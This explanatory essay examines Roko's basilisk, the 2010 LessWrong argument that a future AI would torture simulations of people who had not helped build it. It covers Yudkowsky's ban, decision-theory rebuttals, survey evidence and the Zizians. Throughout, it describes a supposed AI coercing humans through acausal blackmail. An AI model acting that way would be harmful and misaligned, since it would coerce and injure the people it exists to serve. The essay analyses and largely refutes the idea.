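# Does Roko's basilisk discredit MIRI and LessWrong?

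## What did Roko argue, and what happened to his post?

In July 2010, a user called Roko argued on the internet forum LessWrong that a powerful and benevolent future AI would have reason to punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped create it. The argument is known as Roko's basilisk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for just over five years. Critics have held the episode against Yudkowsky, LessWrong and his research institute, MIRI, ever since, and their defenders call this guilt by association. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a polemic against fears of superintelligent AI, uses the basilisk to illustrate the powers that "rationalists" (the community around LessWrong) ascribe to such an AI, although some rationalists say they believe no version of the story.

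### The forum, the institute and the theory of choice

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum on reasoning and AI. Anyone with a few points from other users could post there, so a post could appear without anyone endorsing it. His nonprofit, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was called the Singularity Institute (SIAI) in 2010. It worked towards what Yudkowsky calls Friendly AI, an AI that is far more intelligent than any human and that people could trust to act on human values. Since nobody can write those values down in full, Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, notes that Yudkowsky had called CEV obsolete as early as 2004, but people were still discussing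 it as a plan in 2010.

Roko also drew on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Under the most popular account, causal decision theory (CDT), an agent weighs only what its choice will cause. Newcomb's problem shows how this can go wrong. A nearly perfect predictor offers you a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and lets you take either both or only the opaque one. It has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. A follower of CDT reasons that the contents are already fixed, takes both boxes and almost certainly gets only $1,000.

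The prisoner's dilemma is similar. In the example on LessWrong's wiki page about the basilisk, two players earn $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two CDT agents defect and get $1 each. They do this even when each plays against an exact copy of itself, although the copies will make the same move and would get $10 each by cooperating. Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory (TDT) to do better in such cases. A TDT agent takes account of other agents whose decisions are correlated with its own, even if neither decision causes the other, and two such agents can cooperate if each knows that the other follows TDT. The theory was unfinished, and Yudkowsky's 120-page paper deferred its formal statement. The reasoning does not require the two agents to be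 alive at the same time, and Roko made use of that.

### The argument of the post

In "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", published on 22 July 2010, Roko argued that people who donate most of their money to highly effective charities take it from a few people close to them (a partner, children, friends), who notice and retaliate, and spread it over billions who do not notice. He thought that people who worked on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) had it especially hard, because their families and friends also found the cause weird. The basilisk appeared the next day in a sequel titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick".

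Roko began by supposing that the institute's hopes come true and an AI acting on CEV takes charge of the world. Such an AI would have wanted to exist sooner because, in RationalWiki's paraphrase, more than 150,000 people die every day whom it could have saved. If it reasons like a utilitarian, adding up everyone's welfare, it might accept the suffering of a few people in exchange for an earlier start.

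The AI cannot cause anything to happen in 2010, but people in 2010 can think about what it will do, and if they expect it to punish those who held back, they have a motive to give more. Roko therefore suggested that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than their whole disposable income. Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the victim predicts what the threatener will do, with no message or causal contact between them. LessWrong's wiki page illustrates it with Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, who is not yet born. Alice has read Bob's source code and knows that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she does not. If Bob followed CDT, Alice would see in the code that he would not bother to punish a decision already made, so the threat would be empty.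 If he follows TDT, he can recognise that Alice has something like a copy of his code in her head, so her decision and his are correlated.

In Roko's argument, the AI would have no reason to punish people who have never heard of existential risk, because they cannot respond to the threat. It would threaten people who already give but could give more, who Roko guessed were the least generous half of those working to reduce existential risk. The danger is greatest for anyone who has thought of this possibility, since they have the best chance of modelling the AI, so reading the post would make a reader's position worse. One commenter compared it to the "basilisk" in David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", an image that harms whoever looks at it, and another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

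The victims might be long dead by the time the AI exists, so in RationalWiki's account the AI builds simulations of them and punishes those. This is a threat only to someone who regards an accurate copy as themselves. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, identifies at least four premises that are nearly unique to LessWrong, which is a large part of why the argument sounds so strange to everybody else.

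Roko meant all this as an objection to building an AI on CEV. He thought the punishment unjust and concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated wishes, because it would damage the values it was meant to serve. In the comments he asked for CEV to be replaced with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When another user remarked that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than donations, Roko agreed and sided with the mob. Several later retellings reverse his point by turning a conditional claim (if someone builds this AI, it will punish people who held back) into an appeal for money.

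Roko offered a remedy for donors who were still worried, which is the "trick" in the post's title. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which LessWrong users understood to mean that anything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. The donor firmly commits to giving all the winnings from a lottery ticket to AI research, then buys the ticket. In some branch a version of the donor wins and donates the money, and Roko held that this would fulfil the donor's side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. The versions who lose keep the rest of their money, which would presumably also address their families' complaints. A commenter asked Roko if he was actually doing this, and he answered "sure".

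### Why the threat fails

Once the AI exists, it has nothing to gain by punishing anyone. Punishment can't change what people did in 2010, and it uses resources that the AI could put to other uses. Commenters at LessWrong made this objection at the time, and it is decisive for an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT). Yudkowsky pointed out on Reddit in 2014 that the objection is weaker against other decision theories, including his own. An agent that can keep a promise after it no longer benefits from doing so can also carry out a threat under the same conditions.

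A better answer is to assume the AI uses a decision theory like TDT and work out what it would gain from the threat, which depends on whom it threatens. The figures in this table are invented for illustration. Giving lowers the person's utility by 5, and being punished lowers it by 100. A donation raises the AI's utility by 10, and carrying out a punishment lowers it by 1.

| | AI punishes people who do not give | AI punishes nobody |
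|---|---|---|
| Person who pays when threatened | Person −5, AI +10 | Person 0, AI 0 |
| Person who ignores threats | Person −100, AI −1 | Person 0, AI 0 |

Someone who looks only at the middle column pays, because −5 is better than −100. But an AI that can predict people knows which row a person will choose before it picks a column. Threatening someone who would pay earns the AI 10, so it makes the threat and that person ends up at −5. Threatening someone who ignores threats would earn it −1, so it leaves that person alone, at 0. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky recommended this policy of ignoring all acausal blackmail, while accepting acausal deals that benefit both sides.

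The table assumes that the AI fits its policy to the individual. Suppose it instead commits to one policy for everybody. If a share *p* of people give in, the threat benefits the AI on these figures when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when more than one person in eleven gives in, and the people who ignored it then suffer anyway. In a different discussion, Yudkowsky gave an answer to agents that try to win by committing first. In his example, two players must agree on how to split a sum or both get nothing, and one insists on $6 where the other thinks $5 is fair. The second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand brings in slightly less than $5 on average and the first player gains nothing by insisting. Yudkowsky expects the correct version of this reasoning to cover all such cases. Ignoring threats is good advice, but nobody has proved that he is right,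 and LessWrong's page describes a blackmail-free decision theory as an unsolved problem.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that no human can get into Alice's position. Alice had Bob's code, but nobody has the code of an AI that does not exist. A vague fear that some AI might punish people is no substitute, since what the AI does later has no effect on that fear. The AI would also much prefer to bluff, letting people believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out. To be open to blackmail, a person would have to be able to tell whether something far more intelligent than themselves was bluffing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim even on purpose. RationalWiki compares the problem to an ant trying to model a human.

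Another problem with Roko's own version is that his AI acts on human values, and people generally don't want torture carried out on their behalf. Yudkowsky put the probability that a Friendly AI would do it at about zero, and added that if he expected it of some design, he would build a different one. Later variants avoid this problem. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* describes a version without CEV, in which the AI maximises some quantity that depends on its own existence. Such an AI would have no scruples about torture, but it would face the same difficulty about prediction, and people would have much less reason to want it built.

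Another objection to Roko's argument is also made against Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should live as a believer because any finite sacrifice is small beside an infinite reward or punishment. The title of anthropologist Beth Singler's article, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, refers to the similarity. Roko did reason in this way in the original thread. When a commenter thought one in a billion too high a probability for his AI, Roko replied that even so small a chance could matter with 10<sup>50</sup> lives at stake. The usual reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish the people who believe for the sake of the reward. Similarly, a second AI might punish everyone who helped the first, and Yudkowsky said in 2010 that one could postulate an opposing AI just as reasonably. The hover text of the xkcd webcomic *AI-Box Experiment*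 (2014), reproduced in explain xkcd's *1450*, has a joke along these lines, in which the speaker is working on an AI that will torment everyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people".

Roko could have answered that a real institute was trying to build something like his AI, so it was not an arbitrary invention. That would make the AI more likely than the alternatives, but would not show that it punishes anyone. According to RationalWiki, he conceded the point in 2020, when he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and said that the many-gods objection applies to both.

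### Chronology

- 23 July 2010: Roko publishes the post. Yudkowsky replies angrily, deletes the post and its comments within four hours, and bans the topic as a potential information hazard, that is, information (true or false) that can harm those who learn it or others.
- After the deletion: Roko leaves LessWrong and removes all his other posts and comments.
- A few months later: an anonymous editor adds a passage about the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. It later grows into an article of its own.
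- December 2010: Roko returns briefly and writes that he wishes he had never learned about any of these ideas.
- 17 July 2014: the online magazine Slate publishes David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".
- 21 November 2014: xkcd publishes strip 1450.
- October 2015: LessWrong lifts the ban and puts up its own wiki page on the basilisk.

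## Why did Yudkowsky delete the post?

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in July 2010, said little about them in public for two and a half years, and then discussed them several times on Reddit. Some critics think he changed his story along the way. To judge that, it helps to distinguish the claim that Roko's own scenario would work, so that a Friendly AI acting on CEV would punish people who had held back, from the claim that some variant might work, with a different AI or a better argument. Someone can reject the first claim and still worry that the second is true.

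### The comment and the notice of 2010

Yudkowsky's angry comment under the post was partly an answer to Roko's remark that someone at the institute had had terrible nightmares about the possibility. He called Roko an idiot and told him, in capitals, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He said he was banning the post because it might "give people horrible nightmares" and might "give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail" against anyone foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail. He doubted that anyone that foolish knew the sufficient detail, and he wasn't sure he knew it himself. For readers who wondered why he was shouting about what sounded like a random crazy idea, he said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger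 motive to do extremely evil things, and that people should be extremely conservative about doing that.

The deletion notice, which survives in RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, is shorter and gives harm to readers as the only reason. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that this would justify a shutdown even if everything in the post was false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to drop the topic and ended with "KILLTHREAD", an expression from SL4, an older mailing list where similar ideas had come up before. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a LessWrong thread about the censorship from December 2010, one user regretted having joined "with a fairly callous abandon" in the SL4 discussions that led up to the basilisk.

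### The explanations on Reddit

In early 2013 Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit, where he finally discussed the basilisk. According to RationalWiki, he kept saying that his opponents' arguments were flawed but refused to say why, claiming that an explanation could add to existential risk. RationalWiki considers this evasive, but someone who thought a variant might work would probably refuse too, since pointing out the flaw in an argument can help others repair it. Yudkowsky gave that reason himself in 2014.

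His exchange with Mitchell Porter, another LessWrong user, is probably from the same thread, because Yudkowsky had stayed out of open discussion of the subject until then. RationalWiki cites the exchange without a date. Porter wrote that the censorship was not just meant to spare susceptible people the trauma of imagining that an AI was blackmailing them. He said Yudkowsky had also "judged that acausal blackmail might actually be possible", and thought it bad enough and possible enough to suppress, in case a reader stumbled into "an abusive acausal relationship with a distant evil AI". Yudkowsky replied, "This part is all correct AFAICT" (as far as I can tell).

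Porter did not believe in the basilisk. Elsewhere on Reddit he compared its victim to a man who takes a daydream so seriously that he buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley to stop an imaginary AI from torturing puppies. The words "this part" suggest that Yudkowsky was accepting Porter's account of his motives, but not everything else Porter had said. Still, Yudkowsky plainly admitted that fear of a real threat was one reason for the ban.

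In July 2014, a Slate article brought the subject to a much larger audience. Three days later, Yudkowsky commented on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that a victim would need fairly detailed knowledge of the AI. He compared this to needing such knowledge of Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monster, before it started trying to eat your soul.

Yudkowsky's fullest account followed on Reddit in August. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that somebody could believe he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture whoever thought of it, and then promptly put it on the public internet. This complaint did not depend on Roko being right, because Roko himself believed the idea exposed his readers to torture. Yudkowsky compared him to the villains of "BLIT", the story behind the name "basilisk". The villains spray a deadly image on walls, and the good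 characters try to clean it off.

Yudkowsky said he deleted the post, rather than only shouting at its author, because he could see no benefit to anyone in reading it and was afraid that "some unknown variant" of the idea might be a real hazard, though he had not decided that the idea itself was. He argued that because there was no upside, the probability that the idea was true was irrelevant.

### How far the accounts agree

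Yudkowsky never said that Roko's own scenario would work. In 2014 he claimed that it had struck him as so obviously wrong that he dropped CEV from the argument without noticing and addressed the whole class of similar threats, forgetting that his readers were not professionals in the field. This recollection may be self-serving, but his 2010 comment gives it some support. In that comment he proposed leaving any worthwhile acausal trade to a Friendly AI, which would probably also protect people from real blackmail by cancelling out its effects, so that no superintelligence had a reason to attempt it. Since the Friendly AI is the blackmailer in Roko's post, Yudkowsky does seem to have had a different scenario in mind from the start.

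In 2010, Yudkowsky failed to say clearly that Roko was wrong. He used the weak word "hopefully" for something he later described as obvious, and a reader of the comment and the notice could reasonably think that he took the scenario itself seriously. In 2014, he counted the lack of "lengthy disclaimers" among his errors and added that he would not have written the comment at all if he had known how far the affair would spread.

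The emphasis of Yudkowsky's comments on a possible variant did change. The 2010 comment treats a stronger motive for superintelligences as a danger in itself, which the post may already have created. By August 2014, his concern had become a precaution against something unknown. XiXiDu, a LessWrong user and critic, advised newcomers to read all of Yudkowsky's comments on the topic in chronological order. This advice appears in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a thread that the user FiftyTwo started in November 2014.

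After the press coverage of 2014, while the ban was still in force, another user complained that the explanations "have varied". One implied that Yudkowsky banned the topic only because thinking about it hurt people, while the 2010 comment implied that it made blackmail by a superintelligence easier. The user was replying to somebody who had cited the milder explanation in Yudkowsky's defence, and was right that it left something out. But the 2010 comment gives both reasons in one sentence, so Yudkowsky did not replace one with the other.

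In 2014 Yudkowsky was open about his fear that a variant of Roko's argument might work. He wrote that he was reluctant to describe even one obstacle to the blackmail, and that he was keeping others to himself in case his reasoning had a flaw. In October 2015 a commenter argued that Yudkowsky must have thought somebody could develop Roko's argument into a correct one. Rob Bensinger, who had just introduced LessWrong's new wiki page on the basilisk, replied that Yudkowsky had said so himself later in the text the commenter was quoting.

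The critics have a better case about how strong Yudkowsky's fear was. His 2010 comment sounds much more alarmed than the 2014 account would suggest. But he gave no probability at the time, and someone writing angrily and in a hurry can sound as alarmed about a small risk as about a large one.

### Whether deletion served his aims

Yudkowsky's argument from August 2014 can be put as a comparison. Deleting the post is worthwhile if the chance that some variant is dangerous, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the benefit of leaving the post up plus the harm of removing it. If leaving it up has no benefit and removing it does no harm, any chance above zero is enough, and he was right to call the probability irrelevant. Otherwise, the probability matters a great deal.

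Publishing the post arguably had some benefit. Roko meant it as an objection to building an AI on CEV, and a LessWrong user argued in 2015 that such an objection deserved public discussion. Bensinger answered that on Roko's own view the AI could not blackmail people who had never heard of the idea, so publishing it was a strange way to protect them. Roko could have criticized utilitarian AI with an example that put nobody at risk. According to RationalWiki, he was also an intern at the institute at the time, so he could presumably have raised the matter there in private. These alternatives make Yudkowsky's indignation easier to understand, though they don't show that the objection was worthless.

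Some users defended the deletion as good safety practice. In the same 2015 discussion, one said that a good engineer plans for security holes even in code that looks safe, and compared public debate of the basilisk to running untested code on a critical system. Someone replied that code outsiders never see is more likely to keep its faults. Both comparisons have some merit, but the second fits this case better, because the readers most at risk of distress needed to see the idea's faults.

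Deleting the post hid those faults, because the extensive refutations in its comments disappeared with it. Moderators later removed further discussions, which RationalWiki describes as generally full of counterarguments. Worried readers began writing to RationalWiki's editors because they couldn't discuss the idea on LessWrong, and the editors created their article partly to answer them. The secrecy itself was also frightening. One user in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* had not taken the post seriously when it appeared, but became distressed after reading about the censorship and seeing how seriously other people were taking the idea. The same user attributed much of the distress to existing anxiety, depression and isolation.

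The ban did help people who wanted to avoid the post. Another user in that thread had not seen it, was glad it was gone, and resented the protests because they made people more likely to come across it by accident. But the ban also drew the attention of curious readers, who could find copies elsewhere.

The deletion also provoked an unusual protest. waitingforgodel, who started the thread, had vowed to raise existential risk by 0.0001% whenever Yudkowsky censored something, by sending emails in support of a law that he expected to make an unfriendly AI more likely. A commenter calculated that each such increase would kill about 6,790 people on average. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was the policy he had recommended to Roko for dealing with blackmail.

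Yudkowsky wanted fewer people to think about the basilisk, and by that measure the deletion failed badly. LessWrong users had often posted far-fetched extensions of the forum's ideas, and RationalWiki notes that other users almost always voted these down and ignored them. Roko's post might well have been ignored too. Instead, the ban produced a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes it famous. A commenter in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction had introduced perhaps a hundred more people to the idea. That number must be far too low, since the basilisk has been the subject of a Slate article and an xkcd joke. LessWrong's users could not give their side while the ban lasted, so outsiders told the story. In November 2014, one user in the thread found that RationalWiki's article was the top Google result and that nothing from Yudkowsky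 appeared on the first page. Another thought that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the argument, but that Yudkowsky could not fairly complain because he had censored the alternative.

Deletion doesn't necessarily backfire. One LessWrong user pointed out that people only hear about the censorship that fails, citing Reddit's technology forum, where a bot removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anybody noticed. Roko's post would have been harder to remove quietly, because he was a prolific and respected contributor and many people had already read it. But if Yudkowsky had deleted it without replying in capitals, outsiders would have had less to quote.

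The philosopher Nick Bostrom advises in his typology of information hazards that in many cases "the best response is no response", which means carrying on as though the hazard did not exist. Bensinger argues that if Yudkowsky thought somebody might repair Roko's argument, he should not have rebuked Roko loudly in a public thread. He adds that if Yudkowsky did not think so, or stopped thinking so after some analysis, keeping the ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards with care. The second criticism is harder to answer, because Yudkowsky reacted to the post within hours, in anger, but had five years to reconsider the ban.

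In August 2014, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he regretted the shouting and the missing disclaimers, but he still defended the rule that people should not post possible information hazards. According to RationalWiki, he called the removal of the post "a huge mistake" elsewhere on Reddit. Some LessWrong users thought the August account cleared things up and wished he had given it years earlier. Others in the November thread were less impressed, and one said he had kept deleting discussions of the basilisk and, as far as this user knew, had never apologised to Roko.

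## Did people at LessWrong or MIRI believe the argument?

Most LessWrong users who gave an opinion of Roko's argument rejected it. A few people took it seriously, and it upset somewhat more people than that. Many outsiders inferred from the ban that the site's users believed the argument. Press reports tend to treat belief and distress as the same thing, but a person may think the argument silly and still be unable to stop worrying about it. Others may avoid the subject in case it is dangerous, without having judged the argument.

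### Who accepted it

According to LessWrong's wiki page, commenters broadly rejected the argument at the time. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, by contrast, says commenters found the reasoning so compelling that they complained that reading the post had made their own punishment more likely. But it also recommends the comments to worried readers for their extensive refutations, so both kinds of reply may well have been there. Commenters could also have complained about being exposed to the argument without believing it, since a reader who gave Roko a small chance of being right would still have had reason to object.

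Roko himself came closest to believing it. When he returned in December 2010, he regretted having followed the link that introduced him to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human limits. He wrote that the harm he might have done himself had a small probability, but "not a very small one", more like 1 in 500. So he thought the harm very unlikely, but likely enough to frighten him. According to a second-hand report from a LessWrong chat channel, by 2015 he had come to see the basilisk as a good thing, because one could also trade with a future AI for rewards.

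People at the institute had discussed similar ideas before the post. RationalWiki cites a March 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong user, which presented acausal blackmail as an implication of TDT as Yudkowsky had described it at one of the institute's workshops. According to RationalWiki, people at the institute were actively discussing something like the basilisk internally by July. This shows that they were interested in the problem, as one would expect from people designing a decision theory for an AI, but not that anyone expected to be punished.

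Michael Anissimov, MIRI's former Advocacy Director, is the only person with a senior role there whom RationalWiki quotes in support of the basilisk. In 2013, after he had left, he told fellow neoreactionaries (members of an anti-democratic online movement) that people were "foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". This doesn't show that he accepted the argument, and because he said it after leaving, it is weak evidence of what his colleagues thought in 2010.

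Gwern, a prominent LessWrong user, reported that only a few others seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders claimed to know exactly whom it affected while talking to people it did not affect. In a discussion of the Slate article, another user guessed that perhaps fewer than ten of those who knew the argument believed it, and that somewhat more avoided it because of Yudkowsky's reaction. Both users were insiders who knew the community well but had a reason to play the matter down, and the ban made their impressions hard to check.

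### Distress and avoidance

The first report of distress was Roko's remark about nightmares. He mentioned only one person, someone at SIAI who wished to remain anonymous. Roko was an intern there, so he was in a position to know. In 2015 a LessWrong user said that the person most upset by the basilisk had extremely strong emotions and a tendency to anxiety and obsession, but this may have been a different person.

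The emails to RationalWiki are better evidence, because they came from several people who had no part in the quarrel. The editor who started the article recalled that the people emailing were obsessing over the basilisk "even though they knew intellectually it was a silly idea", so they were anxious about it without believing it. He said the emails stopped once the article was up. RationalWiki also mentions LessWrong posters who tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives, so that a future AI could not reconstruct and torture them. Those posters must have thought there was at least some chance the threat was real.

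People could avoid the basilisk without believing Roko's argument. One user who thought the danger was very low still agreed that when knowledgeable people think something is dangerous, this is some evidence that it is. Anyone who trusted Yudkowsky's judgement therefore had a reason to stay away from it.

### The 2016 survey

The best figures come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, whose organiser included a section on the basilisk so that nobody could speculate from just one or two answers. The "diaspora" was the readership that had moved from LessWrong to other blogs. Of those who answered a question about their reading, only 13% regularly read LessWrong and 64% regularly read the blog Slate Star Codex. The survey drew 3,083 responses, and about 1,500 to 1,600 people answered the questions below.

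| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%): yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%): only because I worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%): only because I worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

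The 5% who called the argument correct surprised the organiser, who knew many LessWrong users and had never met one who thought so. Some of them were confused, since eight of the 75 had said they did not know what the basilisk was. The organiser also suspected that some were joking, because a few percent of people in any poll will agree with something absurd, and regretted not having checked for this by asking whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus.

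Jokes probably account for only part of the 5%. The survey listed an invented story to catch people who claim to have read everything, and only one of the 75 said they had read it. The 2023 census did ask about the hippopotamus, and two of 513 people put the probability at about 100%, though the two surveys aren't quite comparable because typing in a probability takes more effort than ticking "yes".

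A better reason to doubt the figure is that only about half of the 75 said that thought experiments like the basilisk were dangerous for reasons of decision theory. If Roko was right, thinking about his argument puts people in danger, so all 75 should have said this. That leaves about 36 consistent believers, about 2.5% of those who answered. But the 339 who chose the qualified answer seem to have found the logic sound in some sense, so it would be wrong to say that nearly everyone thought the argument worthless.

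The question about danger also gives a rough idea of how many people might have avoided the argument as a precaution. Across the whole sample, 199 people (13%) thought such thought experiments were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, far more than thought Roko was right. Another 447 saw only a social danger, such as a cult using them or everyone involved looking foolish, and 809 (53%) saw no danger.

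Of the 804 people who had worried, 88% did so for no more than an hour. The organiser gave this figure as 93.8%, but mistakenly included the 714 people who had never worried. Twenty-five people had worried for a week or longer, four of them for years. Autism made anxiety about the basilisk more likely, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder increased the likelihood much more. This counts against a suggestion in Slate that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

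RationalWiki quotes only the question about past anxiety, which was whether people had *ever* felt anxious, even for a second. It rightly warns that the participants selected themselves, but then takes the answers as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern". The last row of the table covers ongoing concern, and there 1.8% said yes without qualification.

Self-selection could bias the results in either direction. People interested in the basilisk may have been more willing to answer a long section about it, while those it had hurt most may have left the community, as Roko did. The answers also don't show what LessWrong's users thought in 2010, because about as many respondents had read the argument on RationalWiki (314) as in Roko's post (323). The 2023 census included questions on the probability of God, time travel and a simulated universe, but not of the basilisk, so the 2016 figures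 are still the most detailed available.

### How one person's nightmares became several breakdowns

The claim that people at LessWrong believed Roko's argument goes back to the passage an anonymous editor added to RationalWiki a few months after the ban. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it to protect people's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." According to LessWrong's wiki page, the editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments.

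In a 2014 Slate article, David Auerbach wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the premises that made the basilisk dangerous, but he didn't say who or how many. He also wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeats that sentence as a fact about the community.

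Roko had mentioned one person, but Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice of psychological damage to "at least some readers". Slate seems to have combined the notice with Roko's remark and added the breakdowns. The two men are easy to mix up because Roko's remark survives as a quotation at the top of Yudkowsky's angry reply. The science site IFLScience, in its own *Roko's basilisk*, attributes the nightmares to Yudkowsky.

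LessWrong users quarrelled over a Wikipedia article which stated that, according to Yudkowsky, the basilisk had caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns. One user argued that nobody could produce good enough evidence to remove the claim, such as a denial by Yudkowsky that breakdowns had played any part in his decision. A former Wikipedia administrator replied that none of the three sources cited for the claim supported it. He traced it to an Observer article, which had reported a rumour that one reader had a breakdown, and from there to Roko's remark about nightmares. He also objected to requiring strong evidence to remove a claim but not to include it.

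The administrator was right that on Wikipedia the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to include a claim. But his account of how the error arose leaves out the deletion notice, which is closer to Wikipedia's wording than anything Roko wrote. "Yudkowsky said that the post had psychologically harmed some readers" would have been accurate. Yudkowsky never said how many there were or what had happened to them.

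### The fundraising charge

A more serious accusation is that people used the argument to raise money. In 2015, RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as "an argument used" to persuade people to adopt singularitarian ideas "or even donate money to them". A singularitarian expects superhuman AI to transform the world and wants to shape how it does. Outer Places wrote that Roko wanted everyone to work to appease an all-powerful AI, and Business Insider concluded that people had better help the robots.

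Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, objected that none of these accounts gave an example of anyone using the argument in this way. He thought that other sites had copied the claim from RationalWiki until it looked well established. Bensinger had an interest in clearing his employer, but a single fundraising letter or post that used the argument would have refuted him. By 2021, RationalWiki had changed its introduction to say that the basilisk resembles Pascal's wager in suggesting that people should financially support such ideas. The new wording no longer includes the allegation that anybody used the argument to raise money, but it still leaves out Roko's conclusion that nobody should build the AI.

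The misreading has some basis in the post. Roko wrote that a donor might give even more to avoid punishment, but he immediately added that thinking this way would make the AI more likely to punish them. The institute also made large claims when it asked for money, including an estimate, cited by RationalWiki, that each dollar donated would save eight lives. But that estimate was a promise about what donations would achieve, not a threat against people who didn't give, and the institute's founder had banned the argument that did contain a threat.

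MIRI could still have profited from the basilisk without meaning to. In the 2016 survey, people who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, and so were people who had ever worried about it. The organiser suspected that these people tend to worry about AI in general and donate for that reason, but could not test this with the survey. The amounts suggest that fear of punishment was not the motive. Those who thought the argument correct had given roughly $6,600 in total, about 5% of all reported donations, which was no more than their share of respondents. The most common gift among people who had worried was $10, far less than the whole disposable income that the AI in the argument demands.

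### Ziz LaSota

The best-known case of a community member fearing torture by future AIs is that of Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 hoping to help save the world. Beam (2025) reported in the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* that LaSota could not stop thinking about the basilisk. LaSota wrote on her blog that she came to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

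This is almost the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people who do too little to bring it about, so the threat is a reason to give more. LaSota feared hostile AIs that would punish people for trying to stop them, which is a reason to give up. Mojave, a critic inside the community, quotes her in *The Zizians* as having spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks", so she evidently saw her fear as one of the same kind. Her case shows that someone in the community could come to believe a variant of the argument and suffer badly from it, but not that she or anyone else accepted Roko's version.

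She did not speak for LessWrong or MIRI either. LessWrong barred her. She had accused MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely linked nonprofit, of sexual and financial crimes before she and several followers protested at one of the center's events in 2019.

Her group, the Zizians, was later linked to a series of violent incidents in which six people died, including two of its members. When Beam wrote in July 2025, prosecutors had suggested that LaSota was the force behind the violence but had not charged her with any of the killings. Her lawyer in one of the cases said she was innocent of the charges in it. Beam judged that revenge and mental illness explained the killings better than ideology did. RealClearReligion's *Chatbots May Need a Cult Deprogrammer* (2026) reports that a man accused of one of the killings pleaded not guilty. It describes the group as believing that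 a misaligned AI could torture humanity as factory farms torture animals. That differs from Roko's argument, because such an AI would torture people whether or not they had helped to build it.

Mojave connects the group's behaviour to a different idea from LessWrong, the rule that one should never surrender because people who are known to give in invite coercion. The Zizians took this rule from Yudkowsky's later work on decision theory, and it resembles his advice about acausal blackmail. Mojave objects that they applied it to every conflict, including confrontations with armed police, where refusing to give in does not make the other side back down.

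## Does the episode count against Yudkowsky, MIRI and their case on AI risk?

Critics usually bring up the basilisk as part of a broader argument. Since September 2025, that argument has often been about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestselling book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The events of 2010 support some of the critics' charges much better than others.

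### Judgment

Yudkowsky has spent much of his career telling people how to handle dangers that nobody has faced before. In July 2010 he thought he might be facing a small one, on a forum where he could delete any post. His response made an obscure post famous, and he kept the ban on discussing it for five years while users complained about its effects. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* calls this "a worked example of spectacular failure at community management". A critic can add that the mistake is revealing, because Yudkowsky overreacted to one speculative danger from a future AI and now wants the whole world to take drastic action against another.

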